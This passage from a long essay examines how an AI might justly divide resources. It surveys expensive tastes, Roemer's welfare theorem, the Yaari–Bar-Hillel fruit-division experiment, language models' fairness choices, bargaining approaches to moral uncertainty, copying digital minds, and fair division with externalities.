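Ben's 80 units look like a privilege if he needs so many only because he enjoys nothing but marble palaces. Dworkin imagined a man called Louis who deliberately develops a taste for plovers' eggs and old claret. If Ben also cultivated an expensive taste, so that he needed nine units for each point, equal wellbeing would raise his share to 90 and cut Ana's to 10. She would lose resources because of a change she had no say in. Under equal resources, he would keep 50 units and get less out of them.

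Unlike Louis, some people don't choose their expensive tastes. In 1989 the philosopher G. A. Cohen described Paul, who loves photography, which is expensive, and Fred, who loves fishing, which is cheap. Paul hates fishing, never set out to acquire a costly hobby and can't talk himself out of it, so Cohen thought he had a claim to compensation. Arneson (1989), in *Equality and equal opportunity for welfare*, also made responsibility the test. He wanted people to have equal opportunities for welfare, so someone who ends up worse off through negligence, voluntary risks or cultivating expensive tastes has no complaint, but someone who had worse prospects from the start does.

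Dworkin replied that people don't normally regard their tastes as bad luck. He made an exception for cravings people would rather not have, which he treated more like a handicap. Scanlon (1986), in *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare*, supports this reply with the example of religion. A person may feel guilty because of a religion they hold only because of their upbringing, and equality of welfare would treat the guilt as grounds for compensation. But believers keep their religion because they think it is right, and asking for compensation would treat it as a misfortune.

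Cohen answered that Paul can be glad he loves photography and still be unlucky that it costs so much. This is a good answer to the point about bad luck, but it leaves out the other people in the market. Photography is expensive because other people want the same materials, and most of them didn't choose their tastes either. If Paul has a claim on them because he didn't choose his taste, they can partly resist that claim for the same reason. An AI that followed Cohen or Arneson would also have to find out how each of eight billion people came to want what they want.

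### Unequal needs

If Ben needs four units per point of wellbeing because he is ill, an equal share still leaves him with a quarter of Ana's wellbeing. But the argument about tastes no longer applies, because he can't give up or unlearn an illness.

Dworkin's imaginary insurance is supposed to deal with such cases, but it can make them worse. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Economics and Economic Justice* explains, Roemer pointed out that people who maximize expected utility will choose insurance that moves money away from situations in which extra money does little for them. Suppose a buyer has an even chance of being Ana or Ben. Splitting the 100 units equally between the two situations gives an average of 31¼ points, while putting them all into Ana's gives 50. The policy therefore transfers resources from the sick to the healthy. A cautious buyer would keep some units for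 Ben's situation, but the amount would then depend on the buyer's caution and not on Ben's illness.

Scanlon suggests a different way to separate illness from claret. People with different tastes still share some general interests, such as food, shelter and education. A list of resources is fair if it measures how well people can advance those interests. Ben can then ask for medicine because health is on the list, without first proving that his total utility is low. Scanlon accepts that people have to argue about what belongs on the list. He says "I would strongly prefer" is a weak argument until the speaker explains which interest is at stake.

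A list still leaves open how much help is enough. If Ben's illness were so severe that he needed 100 units for one point of wellbeing, equalizing wellbeing would give him about 99 of the 100 units and leave each of them with about one point. Few people would go that far, so even those who want to compensate for needs have to set a limit.

### Comparing utilities

The unit of each person's utility scale is arbitrary, so no choice Ana and Ben make could show that Ben needs four times as much as Ana. The case for an 80–20 split therefore depends on a claim about wellbeing that their preferences don't contain.

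One could object that people often judge correctly that one person is worse off than another. A nurse knows that a patient in agony is worse off than one with a sore thumb. But the nurse is comparing the patients' pain and injuries, not everything they value. Someone who judges fairness by resources can accept comparisons of pain, which Scanlon's list of interests would allow, and still deny that anyone can put a love of photography and a love of God on one scale.

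Judging fairness by resources also raises a comparison problem, because it requires a way to tell which of two different bundles is larger. Competitive equilibrium from equal incomes (CEEI) uses prices, and the envy test uses each person's own ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related approach, in which there is a reason to transfer something from Jones to Smith if both think that Jones has the better bundle. This shows that anyone who wants to equalize happiness needs an extra argument, not that comparing happiness is always a mistake.

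### Attitudes to risk

In the square-root example, Nash's rule gave Ben only a third of the resource because he disliked gambles. A critic might say that his caution reflects how much each additional unit would benefit him. People often refuse gambles because the last units they could win would do less for them than the first, and a fair rule might take that into account.

Suppose the division should respond to differences in wellbeing, and that the square root of Ben's units measures how well off he is on the same scale as Ana's units. Making the two equally well off would give Ben about 90½ of the 100 units, and maximizing their total wellbeing would give him a quarter of one unit. The Nash rule gives him 33⅓, which matches neither, so it isn't a rough way of responding to real differences in wellbeing. It responds to how people choose between lotteries, and a separate argument would be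 needed to connect those choices with how much Ben should have.

Cautious people give something up in markets too. Ada sold some of her claims on a probe's success, but she got protection from a real risk in return, whereas Ben gets no protection.

### What a list of utilities leaves out

Roemer objected more generally in *The Mismarriage of Bargaining Theory and Distributive Justice* (1986) that a bargaining problem records only utilities, so it leaves out facts about goods, needs and rights that fairness may depend on, such as whether Ben's points come from medicine or from claret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that utilities alone are not enough to identify the market outcome from equal shares.

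The encyclopedia illustrates the problem with a prize that two people cannot split. In one case, either winner would get one dollar. In the other, the first person would get one dollar for winning and the second would get ten. Both Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule select a fifty-fifty lottery in both cases, because rescaling the second person's utility makes the cases identical. That lottery may be right both times, but one would expect the ten dollars to be at least relevant.

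A defender of Nash can try to give the rule a moral basis. Mariotti's *Fair Bargains* derives it from scale invariance and the Suppes–Sen principle, a widely accepted criterion of justice. The principle ranks utilities of 3 and 7 below utilities of 8 and 4, because swapping the two people in the second outcome would give them 4 and 8, which is better for both. This derivation replaces Nash's most controversial condition with a more attractive one, but it does not recover the lost information, because the principle also compares only utilities.

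Xu and Yoshihara (2021), in *Bargaining theory over opportunity assignments and the egalitarian solution*, have people bargain over opportunities. In one example, a school board divides its resources so that pupils have equally good sets of skills they could develop. The same lessons open up different possibilities for different pupils, so the method can respond to unequal needs without asking how happy anyone will be. However, it assumes that everyone's opportunities can be ranked on one common scale. Such a scale is plausible for school skills, but it would be hard to agree on one for a monk and a collector of galaxies.

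### From equal resources to equal welfare

Roemer (1986), in *Equality of Resources Implies Equality of Welfare*, objected that defenders of resources will end up equalizing welfare if they define resources broadly enough. In Scanlon's retelling of the story behind the argument, Andrea and Bob share some corn, and Bob gets less out of it because his body has fewer endorphins, chemicals that affect pleasure. If endorphins count as a resource, dividing the corn equally leaves Bob with fewer resources than Andrea.

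The theorem concerns any rule that divides resources among people with known utility functions. Roemer (1988), in *Distributing Health*, restates its axioms for an agency that gives aid to countries. With people in place of countries, the main ones are:

1. *Domain.* The rule gives an answer for any number of goods and a very wide range of utility functions.
2. *Efficiency.* The outcome is Pareto efficient.
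3. *Symmetry.* If everyone is identical, everyone gets the same share.
4. *Monotonicity.* If the pool of resources grows, nobody's utility falls.
5. *Irrelevance of other information.* Only the utility functions, the resources and the number of people affect the outcome.
6. *Consistency across dimensions.* Suppose the rule hands out some of the goods as planned, and then treats the rest as a new problem in which each person's utility function includes what they already have. It must divide the rest as it had originally planned.

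Only the *leximin* rule satisfies all the axioms, including a minor one about claimants who receive nothing. The rule raises the worst-off person as far as possible, then the next worst-off, and so on. When it is possible to make everyone equally well off without waste, the rule does so.

To see roughly how this works, suppose that Andrea and Bob have 12 units of corn, and that a unit is worth two points to her and one to him. Equal corn would give her 12 points and him 6. The axioms lead to a different division:

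1. Because consistency must hold for every conceivable mix of goods, the rule can depend only on which pairs of utilities are possible. Two problems that offer the same pairs must end with the same pair.
2. Imagine that wellbeing takes both corn and endorphins, that people can share out both, and that there are 12 units of each. A point costs Andrea half a unit of corn and a whole unit of endorphins. It costs Bob a whole unit of corn and half a unit of endorphins. Their positions mirror each other, so symmetry and efficiency give them 8 points each.
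3. Now double the supply of endorphins. By monotonicity, neither of them can fall below 8 points. But 8 points each already takes all the corn, 4 units for Andrea and 8 for Bob, so neither can rise above 8 either.
4. Endorphins are now so plentiful that only corn limits what the two can have. The possible pairs of utilities are the same as in the original problem, so there too Andrea must get 4 units of corn and Bob 8.

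A defender of equal resources can reject the axiom of consistency across dimensions. In the last section's first example, CEEI gave Ana all ten near units and Ben all ten distant ones. Suppose Ben receives the distant units first, and the near units are then divided as a new problem. Both people want near units, so equal budgets now give them five each instead of giving Ana all ten. CEEI breaks the axiom because what Ben has already received is a reason to give him less of what remains. Under the axiom, his earlier share matters only through its effect on his utility, and a defender of equal resources has no reason to accept this.

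Scanlon reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. The story of Andrea and Bob supports counting endorphins when they explain why Bob gets less from his corn. But the axiom also links any two problems whose utilities match, even if they involve different goods and nobody has a hidden resource in either. The most natural reason for such a link is that utility already sums up everything relevant to justice, which is what the theorem was supposed to prove. Scanlon also notes that efficiency and monotonicity measure gains by utility, whereas someone who judges fairness by resources might measure them by the size of people's bundles.

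Roemer answers that the proof needs consistency only for goods that are useful to a single claimant. Such goods hardly ever exist, so he considers the axiom a weak restriction. But the domain axiom requires the rule to handle imaginary cases as well as real ones, and the imaginary cases force the result. He is more doubtful about ignoring other information and gives a good example against it. One country has clean water and a corrupt government that diverts aid, while another has dirty water and honest officials. If aid would save the same number of infants in both, the axioms treat them alike.

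### What the two standards share

Moreno-Ternero and Roemer (2010), in *A common ground for resource and welfare egalitarianism*, show that equal resources and equal outcomes can both follow from one set of axioms. They consider a single resource, such as money for health care, which people turn into outcomes that everyone agrees how to compare. They propose three conditions:

- *Priority.* Nobody gets both more of the resource and a better outcome than someone else.
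- *Solidarity.* When the amount to divide or the number of people changes, those who were already there all gain, all lose or all stay the same, apart from some who had nothing and still have nothing.
- *Composition.* If more of the resource turns up after a division, dividing the extra amount separately gives the same result as starting again with the total.

Only two rules meet all three. One gives everyone the same amount, and the other makes outcomes as equal as possible.

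Priority and solidarity alone would also allow compromises between equal resources and equal outcomes. Suppose there are 12 units of medicine, and each unit adds three points to Ana's health and one to Ben's. Equal resources give them 6 units each, and equal outcomes give Ana 3 and Ben 9. A compromise might equalize the sum of each person's units and points, which gives Ana 4 units and Ben 8. But if the medicine arrives in two batches of 6, the same compromise gives Ana 2 and Ben 4 from the first batch. For the second, it counts the health points they have already gained but only the new units, so it gives Ana 1⅔ and Ben 4⅓. Ana ends up with 3⅔ units instead of 4, and composition rules out the compromise because dividing the medicine in batches changes the totals.

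The mismatch arises because, when the second batch arrives, the rule takes into account the health people have gained but not the medicine they used to gain it. Someone who likes the compromise could keep a record of both. *Impartiality, priority, and solidarity in the theory of justice* (2005), by the same two economists, had defended such compromises as a justification for measures like the Human Development Index. So composition is a questionable reason to insist on either extreme. The result also assumes comparable outcomes and equally deserving people, and it covers only one resource, so there is nothing to trade.

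### Dividing grapefruit and avocados

Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, tested whether people's judgements fit any of these rules. Most of their respondents were young people applying to the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, who found a single question at the end of their entrance examination and had five minutes to answer it. They had to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados justly between Jones and Smith, who could not trade afterwards. The numbers stayed the same while the story changed:

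- *Needs.* Jones's body gets 100 milligrams of a vitamin from a grapefruit and none from an avocado. Smith's gets 50 from either. Neither cares about anything else in the fruit.
- *Tastes.* Jones will pay up to $1 a pound for grapefruit and detests avocados. Smith will pay up to 50 cents a pound for either.
- *Beliefs.* Jones and Smith only *believe* that the fruits contain those amounts of the vitamin, and nobody knows the truth.

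The table shows the percentage of respondents who chose each division.

| Jones gets | Smith gets | Needs | Tastes | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 8 | 9 | 34 |
| 6 grapefruit | 6 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 grapefruit | 4 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 82 | 28 | 51 |
| 9 grapefruit | 3 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 8 | 24 | 4 |
| 12 grapefruit | 12 avocados | 2 | 35 | 7 |

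CEEI gives Jones all the grapefruit and Smith all the avocados. That was the most popular division when the story was about tastes, but almost nobody chose it when the story was about needs. Most people then preferred to give Jones 8 grapefruit and Smith the rest of the fruit, which provides each man with 800 milligrams of the vitamin.

That answer is consistent with equal division followed by trade. An equal split gives each man 600 milligrams, and by bargaining from there they could reach the division that gives each 800. Respondents' choices conflict with equal division when Smith absorbs only 20 milligrams from each fruit. Of 146 respondents, 82 per cent then gave Jones 4 grapefruit and Smith everything else, for 400 milligrams each. Jones would not agree to this if he started with an equal share, because his own 6 grapefruit would give him 600. When the lower number instead described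 what Smith would pay, only 6 per cent chose that division, and 47 per cent gave Jones all the grapefruit. These respondents would reduce one man's equal share to meet the other's need but very rarely to satisfy his taste, which is close to Dworkin's position.

Respondents were willing to compensate Smith only up to a point. When Smith absorbed only 9.1 milligrams per fruit, support for giving Smith and Jones equal vitamins fell to 38 per cent, and another 27 per cent let Jones keep 6 grapefruit.

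Yaari and Bar-Hillel also tested Roemer's worry about lost information, two years before he published it. Their second story about needs had the same possible pairs of benefits as the original, but Jones now needed a second vitamin to absorb the first. Support for equal benefits dropped from 82 to 37 per cent, and support for the division that favours Jones most rose from 2 to 38. The new list mistakenly omitted one of the original options, but only 8 per cent had chosen it. So people weren't choosing by the benefits alone. CEEI does no better here than the bargaining rules, since it picks the same pair of benefits in both stories.

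The question's format may have encouraged people to equalize the vitamins, because each option stated how much each man would get. That could explain why half the respondents equalized believed amounts, even though 800 milligrams according to Jones and 800 according to Smith are not equal quantities of anything. Economists who had weeks to think gave similar answers, so haste was probably not the reason. An AI that corrected the two men's beliefs before dividing would be closer to the third of respondents who chose identical bundles.

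### How language models divide goods

In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) compared people's choices with those of four AI systems from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They used ten problems that Herreiner and Puppe had given to people in 2007, and asked each model 100 times per problem for the fairest division.

One problem has three people, three items and 5 units of money:

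| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Second person | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Third person | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If each person gets the item with their own number, they have 45, 40 and 45. Giving the money to the second person brings everyone to 45, but the third person then envies the first, because item 1 is worth 50 to them. Giving the money to the third person instead removes the envy and leaves values of 45, 40 and 50. Of the human respondents, 55.1 per cent chose equal values and 12.7 per cent chose to remove the envy. GPT-4o equalized the values in 8 per cent of its answers, Gemini in 2 per cent, and the other two models never did. In another problem, without money, 32.6 per cent of people chose equal values, as did GPT-4o in one answer in 100 and the other models in none.

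The human answers are hard to reconcile with the view that freedom from envy is the main test of a fair division. But the problems give everyone's values as numbers on what looks like one scale, which makes it easy to aim for equal values and hides the difficulty of comparing values between people.

The models' answers also changed with the format. When they had to pick from a menu of common human answers, GPT-4o chose divisions with perfectly equal values more than 60 per cent of the time in every problem tested, and Claude did so more than 70 per cent of the time in all but one. Gemini and Llama did so in less than 2 per cent of cases. Hosseini and Khanna found that when the models had to work out a division themselves, they often gave items one by one to whoever valued them most, and made mistakes comparing numbers. Their answers may therefore reflect their arithmetic more than any view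 of fairness. The far more capable models released since then may behave differently.

Neither study can show which division is just. If an AI needs people's consent, it helps to know that 82 per cent of them would take grapefruit from Jones to meet Smith's needs. But that percentage doesn't explain why Jones should give up part of an equal share. Building a model that matched the human choices perfectly wouldn't explain it either, and the model would reproduce any mistakes in those choices. Neither study tested whether people would accept an equal start followed by trade between the claimants, even if the result was a division they would not have picked themselves.

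## Shares for moral theories and other value systems

Many people, unlike the claimants discussed so far, are unsure what they want. One way for an AI to account for their doubts is to give shares to moral theories. The philosopher Harry Lloyd developed the fullest model of this kind in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* (2022). He designed it for one person who can't decide which moral theory is true, but it can be extended to a whole population.

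### One donor and two theories

In Lloyd's main case, a banker plans to give away most of her earnings. She has 60 per cent *credence*, or degree of belief, in a moral theory that favours global health charities, and 40 per cent in one that favours protecting future generations from climate change. The theories agree about everything else. Lloyd imagines that each theory has an advocate who is certain it is true and owns a share of the money equal to the banker's credence in it. Each advocate only wants more money for their own cause, so they have nothing to trade. The banker should therefore give 60 per cent to health and 40 per cent to the climate.

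The most popular rival view tells her to maximize *expected choiceworthiness*. An act's choiceworthiness is the strength of the moral reasons for it according to a theory, and the expected value averages these scores, using credences as weights. Lloyd supposes that, on each theory, a dollar does five times as much good in the favoured cause as in the other. If *h* per cent of the money goes to health:

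1. On the health theory, the donation scores 5*h* + (100 − *h*), which is 100 + 4*h*.
2. On the future theory, it scores *h* + 5(100 − *h*), which is 500 − 4*h*.
3. The weighted average is 0.6(100 + 4*h*) + 0.4(500 − 4*h*), which is 260 + 0.8*h*.

The average rises with every dollar spent on health, so health gets all the money. It would still get all the money if her credence in the health theory were only 51 per cent.

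Defenders of this view say that people should handle doubts about morality like doubts about facts. Lloyd replies that someone who bets on dice repeatedly can expect good and bad luck to average out, whereas a mistaken moral theory is wrong every time it is applied. This difference is real, but one-off bets about facts don't average out either, and decision theorists usually evaluate those by expected utility too.

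### Where the bargaining would start

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply Nash's rule to moral theories, with each theory's credence as the exponent on its gain. They need a disagreement point, and they suggest several:

- *Random dictator.* A lottery picks one theory to decide everything, with chances equal to the credences.
- *Anti-utopia.* Each theory gets the lowest utility it could get from any available option.
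- *An outside default.* The person does nothing, for example, or does whatever is best on non-moral grounds.

The bargaining is only a metaphor, so "there is not obviously any empirical fact of the matter" about what would happen without agreement. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore propose choosing whichever fallback outcome gives satisfactory results. In Lloyd's more principled answer, each advocate falls back on their own share.

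The choice makes no difference to the banker if both theories' utilities are linear in money. But if the health theory's utility is the square root of the fraction of the money that goes to health, its advocate would accept 36 per cent of the money for certain instead of a 60 per cent chance of all of it. This caution weakens the advocate's position, as it weakened Ben's.

| Method | Health's share, both linear | Health's share, square root for health |
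|---|---|---|
| Property rights | 60% | 60% |
| Nash from random dictator | 60% | about 50% |
| Nash from anti-utopia | 60% | about 43% |

In the random-dictator row, Nash's rule is satisfied equally well by the 60 per cent share and by the banker tossing a suitably weighted coin and giving everything to one cause. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like to split their donations would be just as happy with the coin. Nash's rule also cannot handle every moral theory. For instance, a theory that gives extra weight to the worst possible result of a gamble may have no von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities to put into the formula.

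### Trades and contracts

Advocates have more to trade when the person has to allocate time as well as money. Lloyd's example is Kathleen, who is choosing both a career and where to donate. Each advocate owns part of her working hours and part of her wealth. Suppose the future theory implies the world most needs her as a climate researcher, and the health theory implies it most needs her money. The health advocate can sell hours to the future advocate for cash. Kathleen then does more research than she would under an even-handed split of her time, and donates everything she earns to health. But if she can do research only as a full-time career, the future advocate must buy all her hours and may not be able to afford them. In that case Kathleen might take a well-paid job and divide her donations by credence.

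Lloyd sets the terms of such trades without using utilities:

1. List the efficient deals that no advocate would refuse.
2. For each advocate, measure satisfaction with a deal as the fraction of listed deals that they like no better.
3. Choose the deal that makes the lowest satisfaction as high as possible.

Two advocates haggling over a range of acceptable prices usually meet in the middle. Where the middle falls depends on the scale, since the midpoint in hours is different from the midpoint in hours squared. Lloyd has to assume that hours are the right measure, though that is easier to defend than a common unit for two moral theories.

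Contracts can also cover later decisions. In one of Lloyd's cases, two theories have equal credence, and the person has 100 units to spend now and another 100 later. The first theory favours something she can buy only now, and the second favours something she can buy only later. Splitting the money evenly both times gives each theory a score of 750. If the first theory's advocate controls all the spending now and the second's controls all of it later, each theory scores 1,100.

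Such gains depend on which decisions the advocates can negotiate together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who is torn between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to reduce extinction risk or to help homeless people. The utilitarian advocate cares far more about the money, and the common-sense advocate far more about the killing. If they negotiate both choices together, Jenny lets two die and funds the work on extinction risk. If they negotiate each choice separately, they have nothing to trade, and under Nash's rule each choice is settled by a coin toss. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, answer that the negotiation should cover whatever plans a person can decide on at the time. An AI that divided the whole future at once would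 face fewer questions about which choices to negotiate together.

### When evidence and beliefs change

Lloyd doesn't always hold the advocates to their contracts. Suppose again that two theories have equal credence and the person has 100 units now, but this time there is only a 20 per cent chance of another 100 later. One advocate dreads what the other would buy with the later money, so that advocate trades their 50 present units for control of about 75 of the later units, instead of 50, if the money comes.

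When the money does come, Lloyd asks what the advocates would have agreed to if they had known it would. The answer is about 55 units. He thinks a person shouldn't be governed by "the dead hand of her past evidence". But the worried advocate gave up 50 units for protection worth 25 and received only 5. Although this cheats nobody, because the advocates are imaginary, the same policy would make insurance almost pointless between real people. Ada, for example, would not have sold her claims on the probe's success if she had expected the AI to recalculate the bargain after the probe failed.

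He treats changes of belief the same way. If the banker becomes less confident in the health theory, its advocate's share and rights under old contracts both shrink to match her new credence.

A reader of *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* objected online that Lloyd's rule is unfair to theories whose advocates save. Suppose theory A's advocate has invested while theory B's has spent, so A's share of the remaining resources is well above the person's credence in A. The person then becomes more confident in A and less confident in B. The table compares the rule with two alternatives that the reader considered.

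| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence before | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Resources before | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| Credence after | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Reset resources to match credence | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Scale resources by the relative change in credence | 76% | 7% | 17% |
| Add the change in credence to resources | 80% | 0% | 20% |

Under Lloyd's rule, A's advocate loses 20 points just after the person has become more confident in A. Scaling protects the savings but takes resources from C's advocate, although the person's credence in C hasn't changed. Adding leaves B's advocate with nothing, although the person still has 30 per cent credence in B. The reader also suggested letting the advocates vote on a rule in advance, without knowing the size of their shares.

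Lloyd answered other objections in the discussion but not this one. He could say that advocates who want to save can contract to keep the proceeds, but they would have to compensate the others for agreeing. The objection is weaker against equal division among people, since someone who saves part of a fixed endowment keeps it. It applies again if an AI keeps adjusting the shares of value systems as people change their minds.

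### Choices that cannot be divided

Some decisions can't be split in proportion to the credences. For these, Lloyd gives each advocate a lottery ticket whose chance of winning the decision equals the credence in their theory. Advocates can trade tickets or agree on an action before the draw. Each indivisible item gets its own lottery, so when there are many items, the overall split comes close to the credences.

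Deciding by a single lottery can be alarming. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, a runaway trolley will kill two strangers unless you push a man called George in front of it. You have 10 per cent credence in a theory that tells you to push him and 90 per cent in one that forbids it. The theories' advocates can't compromise, so a lottery decides, and George has a 10 per cent chance of being pushed. One of the three philosophers finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". Their alternative is to do whatever the lottery was most likely to select, which saves George but gives the less credible theory no influence.

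### How much is at stake

Shares based on credence ignore how much is at stake according to each theory. Suppose a person has equal credence in two theories, then replaces one with a version on which everything matters a hundred times as much. If her credence stays the same, the new version's advocate gets the same share, and makes the same trades because the new version ranks all options as before. If the person instead maximizes expected choiceworthiness, the amplified theory will usually determine her choice.

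Lloyd replied to a similar objection online that his approach responds to stakes in one sense, because advocates can trade for influence over the decisions that matter most to them. That is true, and such trades explain the gain from 750 to 1,100. But they depend only on how much different decisions matter within each theory, and the objection is about comparing stakes between theories.

Lloyd also replies that such comparisons are impossible. For example, total utilitarianism counts the sum of happiness, while average utilitarianism counts happiness per person. If a unit of each matters equally, raising the population from 6 billion to 24 billion while halving average happiness matters 12 billion times more on the total view than on the average view. Lloyd finds that implausible, and thinks no other exchange rate would look right in every case.

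Lloyd's opponents have a better example, in which two versions of utilitarianism differ only over whether animals count. It seems natural to say that saving a human life matters equally on both. Lloyd denies even this, because only one version would ever let a human suffer for the sake of animals. This shows that the versions make different trade-offs, but one can still suspect that they give the same value to a human life.

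Ignoring stakes does have an advantage. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a woman called Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects can't suffer. But there are about 10¹⁹ insects, so when she multiplies her tiny credence that they can suffer by that number, she concludes that she should devote almost all her time and money to them. With property rights, a credence of 0.1 per cent would give insects 0.1 per cent of her resources before any trade.

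### From one person to many

People's credences differ, so the simplest way to extend the model to a whole population is to give each person an equal share to divide among the value systems they find plausible. Suppose Ana has the banker's credences, Ben is certain of the future theory and Cat is certain of the health theory. If each starts with 100 units, the health theory's advocate gets 160 of the 300 and the future theory's advocate gets 140. A system's share is the average credence that people give it, and every unit can be traced back to a person.

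One alternative is to base each system's share on how plausible experts, or the AI itself, judge it to be. This could give a true but unpopular theory the share it deserves, but it would also let the judges control the shares. A developer who wanted most of the universe for one ideology would only need an AI that rated that ideology highly plausible.

Even when shares come from people, someone must decide whether to use their present credences or the ones they would have after reflection. Lloyd considers an oracle that can reveal which moral theory is true. Each theory's advocate would give up resources to consult it, certain that it will name their own theory and so give them all the resources. This is a sensible way for one person to value moral knowledge, but across a population, committed believers might all agree to let reflection reassign the shares because each expects to win, and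 most would be disappointed.

### Splitting a value system

Another option is to give every value system an equal share, regardless of how many people hold it. This requires someone to count the systems. If utilitarianism and Kantian ethics are the only two, each gets half. If utilitarians then split into two schools that agree about almost everything, the two schools together get two-thirds.

The same sensitivity affects investors who spread their savings evenly over whatever funds they are offered. As Lloyd notes, people often put four-fifths of their money into bonds if the menu has four bond funds and one stock fund, and four-fifths into stocks if the numbers are reversed. It also affects the rule that a person should follow the theory she finds most credible. If 98 theories with 1 per cent credence each recommend one act, and one theory with 2 per cent recommends another, the rule tells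 her to follow the theory with 2 per cent.

Shares that come from people avoid this problem, because the two utilitarian schools can only divide the support that utilitarianism already had, so their total budget in a market would stay the same. But counting can still matter when the advocates bargain over gains. Suppose two advocates with equal shares have 12 units of gain to divide. Nash's rule, which maximizes the product of their gains, gives them 6 each. If one theory splits into two identical copies and every advocate's gain enters the product once, the copies' common gain is counted twice, and the product is largest when their side gets 8 and the other gets 4. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt propose using credences as exponents. Each copy then has half the original exponent, and the result stays at 6 each. Kaczmarek and colleagues omit the exponents and call the difference unimportant for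 their purposes, but it would matter for an AI whose claimants might split on purpose.

Anyone who still wants equal shares for value systems has to discount near-copies. Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, devised a method for this, meant for social media feeds that a campaign can flood with slightly different versions of one message. It needs a measure of the distance between any two items, and a limit beyond which items count as unrelated. A simple version works as follows:

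1. Pick a distance below the limit and link all items that are at least that close.
2. Group linked items that have exactly the same links to everything else.
3. Give each group an equal weight and divide it equally among the members.
4. Repeat for every distance up to the limit, and average the results.

Suppose the two utilitarian schools are 0.1 apart, both are more than 1 away from Kantian ethics, and the limit is 1. At distances below 0.1, all three systems are counted separately and get a third each. At other distances up to the limit, the utilitarian schools share one half and Kantian ethics gets the other half. Averaged over all distances from 0 to 1, Kantian ethics gets 48 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if each system got an equal share. If the utilitarian schools were 0.5 apart, it would get 42 per cent.

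Berriaud and colleagues leave the choice of distance measure open, and for moral theories that choice would be very contentious. Two theories can agree about every decision on Earth but disagree about what to do with a galaxy. The method also gives every item some weight and limits only what people can gain from adding near-copies. It is easy to invent a moral theory unlike any other, such as one that values only a particular arrangement of galaxies. Giving value systems equal shares would reward such inventions even if nobody believed them, which is a good reason to start by giving shares to people.

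### Copying a person

Discounting similar people would be a mistake, however. A million believers with the same creed are still a million claimants, and each should get a full share. So the protection against splitting depends on people being hard to multiply, and digital minds might be easy to copy. If Ada could upload her mind and make 8 billion copies, each with an equal claim, she and her copies would own half of everything.

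Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, discuss the same problem for votes and welfare payments. Once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society has to change one-person-one-vote or regulate their production. A universal basic income would soon need limits on reproduction too. They suggest that two beings with the same functions and experiences have the same moral status, however they came into existence. But for practical reasons they allow unequal treatment, such as limits on the political power of illegally mass-produced copies.

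The obvious remedy for endowments is to make Ada divide her own share with her copies. Copying then takes nothing from other people and gains her no extra resources. The copies would not be poor at first. If Ada's share were one nine-billionth of the Sun's output, a million copies would have 40 billion watts each. But if every copy kept copying itself, each would have only about one watt after 55 doublings. The last copies would be poor through no choice of their own, which is the kind of bad luck that Dworkin thought people should not have to bear. A rule could require anyone who creates a mind to give it a minimum endowment. With a minimum of 1,000 watts, Ada's share would still support 40 trillion minds.

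Equal shares might also be too small for some of these minds. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider minds with superhumanly strong claims to resources. If a digital mind gained a thousand times as much as a human from each unit of resources, equal division would still give them equal shares, just as Lloyd's rule gives an amplified theory no more than the original.

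The distinction between a copy and a child is also unclear. If children receive new shares from a common reserve and copies don't, Ada can change a copy's memories and favourite colour and call it her child. A similarity test would encourage people to alter whatever traits they cared about least. A rule that whoever creates a mind must provide for it from their own resources is harder to cheat, because it treats copies and children alike. But an only child would then inherit twice as much as a child with one sibling, and a child whose parents had already traded away their resources might inherit nothing.

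## Preferences about what others do with their shares

Most of the claimants so far have cared only about what they receive. Ana wanted near units and didn't mind what Ben did with his distant ones. But someone who hates suffering also hates it in other people's galaxies, and someone who loves beauty or freedom is usually glad of it wherever it occurs. Economists call it an *externality* when one person's use of a resource makes someone else better or worse off without any exchange between them.

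### What happens to envy and efficiency

Suppose ten people own one galaxy each, all the galaxies are alike, and Ben fills his with simulations of people in pain. Ana is horrified, but she doesn't envy him, because his galaxy is no better than hers. She objects to what he does with it, which the envy test doesn't cover.

Researchers have tried to extend the test. *The Complexity of Fair Division of Indivisible Items with Externalities* (2023) points out that each person now evaluates the whole allocation, so Ana envies Ben if she would prefer the allocation in which they swap bundles and everyone else keeps theirs. How much a galaxy counts then depends on whom she compares herself with. Suppose a galaxy is worth 10 to her if she owns it, −50 if Ben owns it and 0 if Cat does. It counts for 60 in her comparison with Ben and 10 in her comparison with Cat. The new test therefore reflects her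 objection to Ben having more galaxies than she has, but not her objection to his having any at all, since swapping two identical galaxies would still leave him with one to misuse.

The new test is also harder to pass. When people care only about their own indivisible items, there is always a division in which Ana's envy of any other person would disappear if one item were removed. Connor, Narayan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tight Asymptotic Bounds for Fair Division With Externalities* that this guarantee fails once people care about each other's items. The number of items that must be removed can grow in proportion to the square root of the number of people (about 90,000 for eight billion people), even if everyone is concerned about the same one person.

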